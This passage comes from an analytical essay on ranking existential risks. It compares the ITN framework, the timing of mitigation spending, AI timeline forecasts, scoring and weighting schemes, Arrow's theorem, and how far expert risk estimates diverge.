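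All three signs are forecasts of how neglected and how tractable the work will be later, so they belong inside those two terms. An assessor who corrects the spending figure and then adds points for urgency counts the same thing twice. Giving soonness a separate vote can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether these concepts make thinking about existential risk muddier. They probably do when people score them from one to five. A spending forecast is also hard to make, but two people who disagree about it can measure their disagreement in dollars.

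A single arrival date may also be too crude. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that asteroid risk is spread roughly evenly over time, while climate change is likely to have moderate effects soon and possibly large ones later. If climate change had very large effects within ten years, the cause would probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than accumulated warming, and preventing that would take different work. It makes sense to split such a risk by period before calling it near or distant.

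### Spending now on a danger twenty years away

Suppose B arrives in ten years, C in fifteen and A in twenty, and a donor has $10m to spend this year. The earlier scores compared spending $1m a year on each risk until it arrives, which comes to $10m for B but $20m for A. Comparing gifts of $10m therefore halves A's score, from 0.0004 to 0.0002, while B's stays at 0.00015.

Now suppose that yearly spending on A grows steadily until it is ten times higher when A arrives. The world will then have spent about $39bn on A, instead of $10bn with a flat budget. The table leaves out past spending and keeps the budgets of B and C flat.

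| Risk | Fall from doubling all spending before it arrives (points) | Spending before it arrives | Fall per $10m given now (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | $0.75bn | 0.00067 |
| A, growing budget, early work brings in more work | 0.2 | $39bn | 0.00051 |
| A, flat budget | 0.2 | $10bn | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.15 | $10bn | 0.00015 |
| A, growing budget, early work only adds to the pile | 0.2 | $39bn | 0.00005 |

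If early work on A only adds to the total, the coming tenfold growth in funding cuts its value to about a quarter and puts A below B. The second row assumes instead that others build on the early work, so that each early dollar leads to ten dollars' worth of work on A, perhaps by training researchers who go on to train others. The gift is then worth more than twice what it would be with a flat budget, and three dollars' worth of work per early dollar would be enough to match B. Only work beyond the tenfold growth counts, since that growth would have happened without the early donor.

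### More leverage, worse aim

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that early action is "higher leverage, but more easily wasted". He had given his reasons in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which describes someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the most important risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work without her. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and it favours waiting.

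Other effects favour starting early. Correcting a movement's course helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and organisation improved early bring benefits for longer, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence. Ord was least certain about this last effect, and knew of examples from business that covered only a couple of years.

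He thought it quite plausible that early research on specific risks has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction has ten times the value it would have later. If both guesses are right, the choice between kinds of work makes a hundredfold difference, far more than the choice between A and B. He recommended concentrating on growth and direction for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. He allowed for some early research, mainly to test whether a risk is credible and to win academic respect for the field.

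That advice relied on surveys that put human-level AI some 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt asks what to do when nobody knows the date. Many people will be able to work on a risk that arrives late, but only those alive and working now can do anything about one that arrives early. He compares safety work for two cases, one where human-level AI comes within twenty years and one where it comes in the fifty years after that. For each,

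value of extra work = p × n / r

where p is the chance of facing that case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is all the work that people will have done on it by then.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated how the early and late cases compare. In the median view, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the early case would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 makes work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the late case.

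His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so extra work is worth more in the case that has received less to date. The median estimate was that the early case had received a third as much work as the late one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which is below 1, so the late case ranks higher.

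Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He tentatively concluded that early scenarios deserved more attention. The estimates can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to 153, using the highest. He also warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

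### Which catastrophe comes first

If A, B and C are independent, their order doesn't change the total risk over the century, but it does change each one's share of that total. Suppose B comes first and has a 50% chance of happening. If A would have a 10% chance of striking when B doesn't happen, then A has only a 5% chance of being the catastrophe that occurs.

Cotton-Barratt's p corresponds to the 5%, because it already allows for the chance that humanity never reaches the later risk, A. Multiplying it again by the chance of surviving B discounts A twice. The formula has no matching discount for the early risk, B, although preventing B gains nothing if A strikes later. Over the whole century, B's 50 points should therefore shrink to 45 before they are compared with A's 5.

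The same reasoning applies to risks beyond this century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because surviving this century protects less of the future if later centuries are just as dangerous. That lowers the value of everything on a list covering one century by the same proportion, so the order stays the same, except that work whose protection lasts into later centuries moves up.

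Order matters much more when one risk comes from a technology that changes the others. For example, B might be the danger from a new technology that would provide tools to halve A, from 10% to 5%, if humanity survived its arrival. Leaving C aside, total risk would then be 7.9%. Making the technology safe would lower total risk to 5%, but preventing the technology would raise it to 10%, because A would stay at 10%. If the technology instead raised A to 15%, total risk would be 17.6%, and preventing the technology would lower it by 7.6 percentage points, more than twice B's own probability. An estimate of A therefore means little unless the person who gave it explains which technologies they expected to come first.

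*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers which arrival date for superintelligence would be safest. A later date allows more time for safety work, but also means more years of exposure to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might end. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives rough numbers for these dangers, mainly war and biological weapons. Assuming that humanity avoids an AI takeover and an extreme concentration of power, its two estimators put the chance of avoiding the other dangers over roughly the next century at 97% and 98.5% if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. For 2045, they give 95% and 95.5%. Waiting eighteen years would thus lower that chance by two or three percentage points, or between 0.1 and 0.2 a year. On those figures, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI itself by one or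 two points to be worthwhile. The estimators describe several of their numbers as guesses, but they think it quite likely that takeover risk is lower if AI comes later.

### Using AI forecasts to move AI up the list

Expected dates for advanced AI have moved much closer. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), reports that over five years the average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from about fifty years away to about five. He also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Dates like these have become an argument for putting AI first, and 80,000 Hours has shifted its work towards AI. But its case doesn't depend entirely on speed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes a rapid transformation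 of society, but adds that AI could help malicious people design biological weapons even without such a transformation.

An earlier arrival date should affect a risk's ranking mainly by shortening the time to prepare. If AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2070, the century still contains the same risks, but there is less time to work on this one. That may make the danger greater, and it makes each piece of work a larger share of all the work done before AI arrives. But the number of people working on AI safety has also grown quickly, which has the opposite effect.

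The usual objection is that anyone who moves AI up for this reason is betting on a forecast. Ord has some sympathy with this. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that professionals in the field may already have gone from hedging to "actively betting" on it. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts by 2028, his single most likely year, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still thought it was likely a decade away.

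It can make sense to prioritise work on early scenarios even when later ones are more likely. The choice depends at least as much on how much safety work other people will do as on when the risk is likely to arrive. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Suppose that a later arrival would receive ten times as much safety work as an early one, and that today's work is equally relevant to both. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, work on the early case is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 for the later one, and it remains worth more as long as the chance of early arrival is above one in eleven. If the later case would receive only three times as much work, work on the early case is worth 0.6, less than work on the later one.

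Planning too heavily around an early date has risks. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if AI failed to arrive on schedule, people might stop listening to those who had worried about it, and Ord has the same fear about 2027. Slow projects can also keep most of their value. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord estimates that the chance of it coming too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. However, *Broad Timelines* adds that the present neglect of AI safety is a further reason to prefer direct work now.

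Forethought suggests that different people should plan for different AI arrival dates. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if fully automated AI research arrived in 2035 than if it arrived in 2027, because power would be less likely to end up with very few people. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk by about 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. It is less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time, and advises them to plan for a date closer to 2035.

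## When frameworks share no unit: scores, weights and votes

Converting soonness into marginal value requires a forecast of how much the world will spend before a risk arrives. Many people who rank risks have no such forecast, or don't trust the one they have. Others have only verbal judgements, such as "very sudden", with no obvious equivalent in percentage points. Both groups usually score each risk on each framework and then look for a way to combine the scores.

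### Adding points on a log scale

The most careful scheme of this kind is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written mostly in 2017. It scores a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability, which correspond to the three terms of ITN, and adds the scores. Two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so one point means a factor of about 3.2. Because the scores are logarithmic, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the three terms.

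Rubrics fix what each score means. Removing a 10% risk of extinction scores 16 for scale, and removing a 1% risk scores 14. A problem that receives $100m a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1bn scores 4. Solvability is 6 if doubling the money would solve 10% of the problem, and 4 if it would solve 1%. The table interpolates between these steps to score the invented risks.

| Risk | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
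|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| A | 16.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 25.2 |
| B | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 24.4 |

The order is the same as for ITN because the calculation is the same, and C's lead of 0.8 points over A corresponds to the earlier factor of 2.5. The totals can also be converted back into reductions in risk. According to 80,000 Hours, one extra person lowers existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points when working on a problem that scores 24, and by 0.001 on one that scores 28. C scores 26, so one extra person working on it should lower the risk by 0.0001 percentage points. The rubric treats $1m as equivalent to ten people, which gives 0.001 percentage points per $1m, the same as before.

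80,000 Hours, which has since dropped numerical scores, was reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differed by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. It treated a gap of 3 or less as a close call. The three invented risks are all within 2 points of each other, so by this standard their order is uncertain. Rounding each score to a whole number would even tie A with C at 26.

Personal fit could easily decide between B and C. The scheme gives up to 4 bonus points for it, with 2 for a reasonable fit and 4 for someone who could be a world leader in the field. Someone who could be a world leader in B and is a reasonable fit for C would score B at 28.4 and C at 28.0.

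The scheme's main advantage is that a point has a fixed meaning, and this also constrains anyone who wants to add a score for soonness. Three extra points would put B first, at 27.4, but adding them means claiming that B's early arrival makes a dollar spent on it about 32 times as valuable. Few people who add three points for soonness would defend that figure.

### Taking the average too late

Averaging log scores understates a risk whose size is uncertain. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability*, points out that the average of several log scores is lower than the log score of the average. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Its average size is about 5%, which scores 15.4 points for scale. An assessor who instead averages the two scores, 16 and 12, gets 14, the score of a 1% risk. The uncertain risk then ranks below one that is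 certainly 2% and scores 14.6, although removing the uncertain one would do two and a half times as much good on average.

The error from averaging logs grows with the uncertainty. In an example from St Jules, a quantity has a 10% chance of being a billion and is otherwise a million. Its average is about 101 million, but averaging the logs gives about 2 million. This lowers the score by 3.4 points, which is most of the gap that 80,000 Hours wanted before it trusted a verdict. The error penalises long shots, which make up much of the work on existential risk.

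People can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. Somebody who thinks a problem's solvability is "somewhere between 4 and 6" will naturally write down 5, which means that doubling the money would solve 3.2% of the problem. But scores of 4 and 6 correspond to 1% and 10%, and if every percentage in that range is equally likely, the average is 5.5%. St Jules accepts that low values may often deserve more weight, and that people may already be too generous to long shots for other reasons, in which case the two errors partly cancel. The remedy is to average the percentages before taking the logarithm.

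Logarithmic scores also cannot represent harm, because a negative number has no logarithm. Suppose a project has an even chance of lowering total risk by 0.002 points or raising it by 0.001. Its average effect, a fall of 0.0005, is easy to score, but the bad case has no score of its own. An assessor who works only with scores may leave out the bad case and so rate the project four times too highly.

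A commenter on the post, Sanjay, thought these were edge cases or demands for spurious accuracy, and asked for an example of an organisation that had made a wrong decision because of them. St Jules could offer only one doubtful score, the 2 that 80,000 Hours had given health in poor countries for neglectedness. About $300bn a year was being spent on it, and the rubric reaches 0 at $100bn. St Jules was more worried about individuals who write analyses alone than about organisations whose work is reviewed. That seems a fair assessment of how much damage the error has done. But estimates for existential risks often span a factor of 100, so the error shouldn't be dismissed as pedantry.

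The same post discusses correlated factors, the problem that earlier dropped A from second place to last. St Jules notes that multiplying averages can also give too low an answer when size and tractability tend to rise together. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product of the averages is a quarter. The average of the product is a third if the factors always match, and a sixth if one is always 1 minus the other. In more extreme cases, the error can be arbitrarily large.

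However, St Jules also derives a practical limit on the error. If one factor stays within a known range, the error can't exceed the distance from that factor's average to the ends of the range. Suppose A's tractability averages 2% and certainly lies between 1% and 4%. Then the true value of an extra million is between half and twice the original 0.0004, or from 0.0002 to 0.0008, whatever the correlation between A's tractability and its size. A still ranks above B, at 0.00015, and below C, at 0.001, so nobody needs to estimate the correlation.

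### How weights decide

Most scoring systems are less strict about what a point means. Assessors mark each risk out of ten on several criteria, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. Suppose A gets 8 for size and 3 for soonness, while B gets 6 and 8. If size has a weight of w and soonness has the rest, the totals are

A = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

A wins only if w is above five sevenths, or about 71%. Weights of 70% and 75% for size both sound reasonable, but only the second puts A first.

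The weights also mean nothing until somebody fixes the scales. A's mark of 3 for soonness might reflect an arrival in twenty years, and B's 8 an arrival in ten. Another assessor, comparing both dates with a century, might give twenty years a 6. A then needs a weight of only 50% on size to win. Two committees could agree on the facts and on a 60% weight for size, and still choose different risks because one marks soonness more steeply. Before setting a weight, they need to agree on a trade-off, such as how many percentage points of risk would make up for ten years' delay.

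Adding marks is also the wrong way to combine the parts of ITN. A huge and neglected risk that nobody can reduce might get 10, 10 and 0 out of ten, for a total of 20. It would rank above a risk with three marks of 6, although money spent on the first risk would achieve nothing. Multiplying the marks gives the first risk zero and puts it below the second.

Log scores avoid this problem, but only if their weights are equal. Someone who cares especially about large risks might count the scale score twice. A would then lead with 41.2, against 39.4 for C and 39.3 for B. Doubling a log score squares the underlying number, so a risk ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, which a funder who wants to lower total risk has no reason to accept.

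### Rankings that depend on who else is on the list

Many methods express each score as a share of the total for everything on the list, rather than against a fixed scale. This can produce rank reversal, in which adding or removing a third option changes the order of two others. It happens with the invented risks if an assessor measures neglectedness as one divided by spending and gives it the same weight as size.

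| Risk | Share of total size | Share of total neglectedness | Average | Average if B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.7% | 87.0% | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| A | 74.1% | 8.7% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| B | 22.2% | 4.3% | 13.3% | – |

C leads while B is on the list, but deleting B, which came last, puts A ahead of C. B was fairly large but hardly neglected, so it diluted A's main strength much more than C's. If the assessor had multiplied the two scores, A would have scored twice as much as C with or without B.

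This reversal comes purely from the arithmetic, unlike the earlier one, in which A's existence made work on B less useful. Researchers have argued about the distinction since the 1980s, mostly when discussing the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives scores by comparing options in pairs. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, report that the method's inventor, Thomas Saaty, and his colleague Luis Vargas defended some reversals by arguing that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. That defence works when the new option provides information about the others, but B provided none here.

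A published case comes from ELECTRE, a family of methods that engineers have used to choose highway designs and sites for nuclear waste. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2006), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, used data from a real search for a wastewater plant site in Ireland, with five possible sites and seven criteria. ELECTRE II compares the sites in pairs, ranks them once from the top down and once from the bottom up, and merges the two rankings. Site 2 came first, site 5 second and site 3 third. When the researchers made site 3 worse by one point on every criterion and changed nothing else, sites 2 and 5 tied for first place.

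The top-down ranking had tied sites 2 and 5 both times. In the bottom-up ranking, site 5 had first shared second place with site 3, then moved up to tie with site 2 when site 3 became worse. Wang and Triantaphyllou accept that this follows from the logic of the method, but consider it undesirable because it leaves a ranking open to manipulation. They also ran the test on thousands of randomly generated problems and found that reversals were usually more frequent when there were more options. They note that methods that multiply scores are immune to most such irregularities.

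The order can change even if the list stays the same. NASA once asked astronauts to compare 20 capabilities of a planned lunar space station in pairs, saying only which of each pair mattered more or whether they tied. An analyst then had to choose a number for "matters more", and NASA's manual used 2. Mazurek and Calvo repeated the calculation for six of the capabilities. Rubbish removal came third and a table fourth when they used 2, but the two swapped places when they used 6, although the astronauts' judgements had not changed. Deriving the scores from the geometric mean of each option's comparisons instead made the two capabilities tie whichever number was used.

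One way to prevent reversals is to score every option against fixed reference points instead of against the other options. If a 10% risk counts as full marks for size and a $50m budget as full marks for neglectedness, A scores 0.55 and C 0.525, whether or not B is included. This stops the reversal but doesn't make the scores right, because the reference points act as another set of weights. With 20% as full marks for size, A would drop to 0.3 and C would lead with 0.51.

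### Counting criteria as votes

A group that can't agree on weights may put one risk above another if most criteria favour it. This requires only a ranking of the risks on each criterion, which is often all that people have. The invented risks rank as follows on each criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A | B | C |
| Neglectedness | C | A | B |
| Soonness | B | C | A |

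A beats B on size and neglectedness, B beats C on size and soonness, and C beats A on neglectedness and soonness. Each win is by two criteria to one, and the wins form a cycle, so none of the three ranks first.

A committee that decides in two rounds may not notice the cycle. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. Whoever sets the agenda therefore chooses the result. Adding tractability, which gives the order C, B, A, removes the cycle but still doesn't produce a ranking, because C now beats A by three criteria to one while B ties with both.

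Awarding points for places doesn't help either. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so each of the three risks gets 3 points. Someone could also easily break the tie dishonestly by adding a risk D that comes immediately after B on every criterion. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B now wins with 6 points, ahead of A with 5, C with 4 and D with 3. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) found such reversals in a Borda-type method, simple weighted scoring and the analytic hierarchy process.

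All these methods also ignore margins. A would get the same vote on size if it were a 3.1% risk instead of a 10% one.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn several people's rankings into one ranking for society, and proposed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Applied to criteria instead of people, they are:

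- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever order each criterion gives.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion puts one risk above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two risks depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion that the overall ranking must follow whenever it puts one risk above another.

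Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. The methods above violate different conditions. Majority voting gives no ranking when there is a cycle, Borda points violate independence, and ranking by size alone makes size a dictator.

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) applies Arrow's theorem to how scientists choose between theories when one is more accurate and another simpler. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can weigh such criteria differently without being irrational, so there are many acceptable rules for choosing and no way to single out one. If Arrow's conditions apply, however, there are no acceptable rules.

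Okasha favours a way out that comes from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than the rankings that Arrow's rules receive. Numbers help, but only if they allow some comparison between criteria. Knowing that A leads B by more than B leads C on a single criterion, such as size, is not enough. One way to allow the comparison is to measure every criterion on a scale with a true zero and no negative values, so that a percentage gain on one can be weighed against a percentage loss on another.

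The terms of ITN fit this description. A is 3.33 times as large as B and twice as neglected, but B is 2.5 times as tractable, so A scores 3.33 × 2 / 2.5, or about 2.7, times as high as B. This ratio is the same in dollars or euros, and adding a risk D doesn't change it.

Avoiding Arrow's theorem brings back Kuhn's problem, as Okasha admits, because many rules now satisfy the conditions. One could multiply ITN's three terms as they are, or square the size first. There is a good reason to multiply them as they are, because their product is the marginal value that a funder wants to know. Squaring one of them would measure something else.

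Soonness has no such definition to settle its weight. Suppose B arrives in ten years, C in fifteen and A in twenty, and a funder wants to adjust the ITN results for this. The order stays C, A, B if halving the wait doubles a risk's priority, but B overtakes A if halving the wait quadruples it. Both rules treat time as a measurable quantity and satisfy Arrow's conditions. Choosing between them requires a reason why time matters, such as the amount of work other people will do before the risk arrives, and a funder who has that reason can usually include it directly in the estimate of marginal value. Sharpness is even harder to weight, because people can often say which of two risks is sharper but not by what factor.

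Michael Morreau replied to Okasha that some criteria can't vary in the way Arrow's first condition requires. If one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily so, and a rule needn't handle the opposite case. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts much of this but answers that impossibility results also hold for many restricted sets of rankings. Morreau's objection is weaker for existential risks because size, spending and arrival dates can all change, and the three orders in the example already produce a cycle. Jacob Stegenga made the opposite complaint, that criteria are rarely comparable enough for Sen's solution to work. Okasha saw little disagreement, since he had claimed only that it works in some cases.

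Other replies require less of the measurements or of the result. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes that all criteria use a shared set of grades. A panel ranking existential risks could define "severe" as above 5% for size and within ten years for soonness. These fixed grades can't shift when somebody adds an option. But treating a 5% risk as equally serious as a ten-year deadline amounts to weighting the criteria. *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017) argues that a choice can be rational enough without meeting every condition perfectly. A funder might reasonably accept this, as long as it keeps the condition that stops people from manipulating the list.

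### Thresholds and averages over models

Some organisations avoid weights by setting a minimum probability. A foundation might consider only risks of at least 1% and rank them by neglectedness. A would come first and B second, but C would be excluded, even though an extra million does the most good there. If the minimum were 0.5%, C would be included and would come first. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and an error of that size is enough to put C above 1%. Minimums are also sensitive to how people divide the risks. With a minimum of 2%, splitting A into ten parts of 1% each would exclude the largest risk.

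A related rule ranks by one criterion and uses the others only to break ties. It satisfies every Arrow condition except non-dictatorship. Estimates given as percentages, such as 10% and 3%, almost never tie, so the other criteria would hardly ever matter. Okasha objects to using the rule for scientific theories because real data contain noise, so a theory that fits them slightly better may not be a better theory. Estimates of existential risk are much noisier than most scientific data, so it would be odd to let a difference between 3.0% and 2.9% override a hundredfold difference in neglectedness.

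Thresholds are still useful for saving work. Suppose a risk has a 0.0001% chance and the same $50m budget as C. Even if doubling that budget removed the risk, an extra million would buy only 0.000002 points on average, far less than it buys on B, so there is no need to spend a month estimating the risk's tractability. A threshold also makes sense when it reflects a real constraint, such as a charity's legal duty to spend its money in one country.

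The critics of Ord's chapter suggested averaging over models, in which the analyst combines several models' predictions of the same quantity and gives more weight to the more credible models. This suits some disagreements in this field, such as how much good a single gift of $10m (rather than $1m every year) would do if made while spending on A was expected to grow tenfold. The gift to A was worth 0.00051 points if early work attracts more work, and 0.00005 if it only adds to the total. Somebody who finds the two models equally likely can average them to get 0.00028. That puts A above B, where the same $10m buys 0.00015 points, and below C, where it buys 0.00067. A stays ahead of B as long as the first model has at least a 22% chance of being right.

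Size and soonness measure different things, so they are not rival models whose predictions can be averaged. "A has a 10% chance" and "B will arrive first" can both be true. Averaging the risks' ranks on each criterion is possible, but that is Borda's method again, with the same three-way tie. In machine learning, analysts can also set the weights by checking how well each model predicted known results. No such record exists for existential catastrophes, so the weights would have to come from judgement. The critics' suggestion can therefore help people who disagree about how the world works, but not the two people who agreed on the facts about AI and nuclear war and couldn't agree on how much soonness matters.

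### Checks on a scoring system

A panel that has to use scores can guard against the worst abuses by fixing the criteria, scales and weights before anyone sees how the risks perform. Okasha mentions a similar reason for Arrow's first condition: the rule for counting votes should be settled before the ballot opens. In the earlier contest between A and B, anyone who already knows the marks also knows that the winner changes at a weight of 71%, and can choose 70% or 75% to get the result they want. The panel could have one group set the weights and another do the scoring. If it later changes a weight, it should publish the results under both the old and new weights.

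Criteria that measure the same thing are harder to spot. Suppose a panel replaces neglectedness with three criteria: little money, few staff and few organisations. All three rank C first, A second and B third. With size and soonness, the panel now has five criteria. C beats A by four to one, A beats B by four to one, and C beats B by three to two. The cycle disappears only because the panel counted neglectedness three times. Suddenness and low tractability can overlap in the same way.

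A simple test for double counting is to imagine changing one fact and see which scores would change with it. If a tenfold rise in C's budget would lower three scores together, those criteria should share one weight. Deleting a criterion on which every risk scores the same is another useful test, because it should not change the ranking. Wedley (2004) discusses cases in which such a deletion reversed the ranking in an analytic hierarchy, and attributes the reversals to weights set without regard to how the scores were scaled.

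## Testing whether the order survives doubt about facts and values

A panel that fixes its weights in advance can still publish the wrong order if its estimates are wrong. The chances of existential catastrophe are especially hard to check because no such catastrophe has ever happened, and people who have thought about them for years disagree by factors of hundreds.

### How far the estimates differ

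*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even Ord's margin of error, a factor of three either way, surprisingly precise, and suggests that his estimates may still be uncertain by orders of magnitude despite all his research. A risk he puts at 10% could be a hundred times smaller, though not a hundred times larger.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gathered estimates from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Most of the disagreement is also not visible in the medians. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders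 on x-risk* reports that estimates for extinction through AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

The table compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' medians and with a calculation in Grilo (2022), *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*. A reader quoted the medians in the discussion of the institute's announcement.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Grilo: extinction through a catastrophe this century |
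|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.84% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.22% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.30% |

AI ranks first in every column, but engineered pandemics rank second for Ord and last for the others. The nuclear estimates differ by at most a factor of about four, while the pandemic estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, so the disagreement over which of the two ranks second is mostly about pandemics. Some of the gap in the pandemic estimates comes from definitions, because Ord also counts collapse and dystopia, but definitions would have to account for a more than 300-fold difference to explain all of it.

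Grilo combined Metaculus forecasts of how many people various catastrophes would kill with guesses about whether the survivors would die out. He concluded that nuclear war accounts for 7% of total existential risk, an order of magnitude more than Ord's 0.6%. His absolute figure for nuclear war is only three times Ord's. The rest of the difference comes from his estimate of total risk, which is about a quarter of Ord's, so a risk of any given size makes up a larger share of it. Grilo also noticed that the forecasts were inconsistent, because they gave a 4.2% chance of losing over 95% of humanity to any cause but a 7.2% chance of losing it to AI alone.

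Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not materially change each other's views in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. They think this is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Recruitment may also have mattered, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

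A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to believe about long-term risk either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is some reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow AI progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous fast progress is.

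More recent estimates for AI still vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to suppose that AI advances rapidly by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. These estimates describe different events and don't belong in one column. Those in *Prioritization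 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are even less comparable, because its 272 experts could count a loss of $100bn as catastrophic.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("one in...") gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the organisers had not tested this. Anyone collecting estimates for a ranking should at least use the same format for every risk.

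### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a weakness of very small estimates. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The chance a reader should use also includes the possibility that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

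If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The mistake could be in the underlying theory, in the model built from it, or in the calculation, so the chance that the argument is sound is the product of the chances that each is correct. One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, though mostly in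 rounding and transcription.

If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. With a middling estimate, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. A second, independent argument for the low figure makes it more reliable, because both arguments would have to fail.

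Differences between tiny risks in a ranking are therefore mostly illusory. If one risk is estimated at one in a billion and another at one in ten million, applying the failure rates above to both arguments gives 1.001 and 1.1 in a million. The hundredfold gap shrinks to about 10%.

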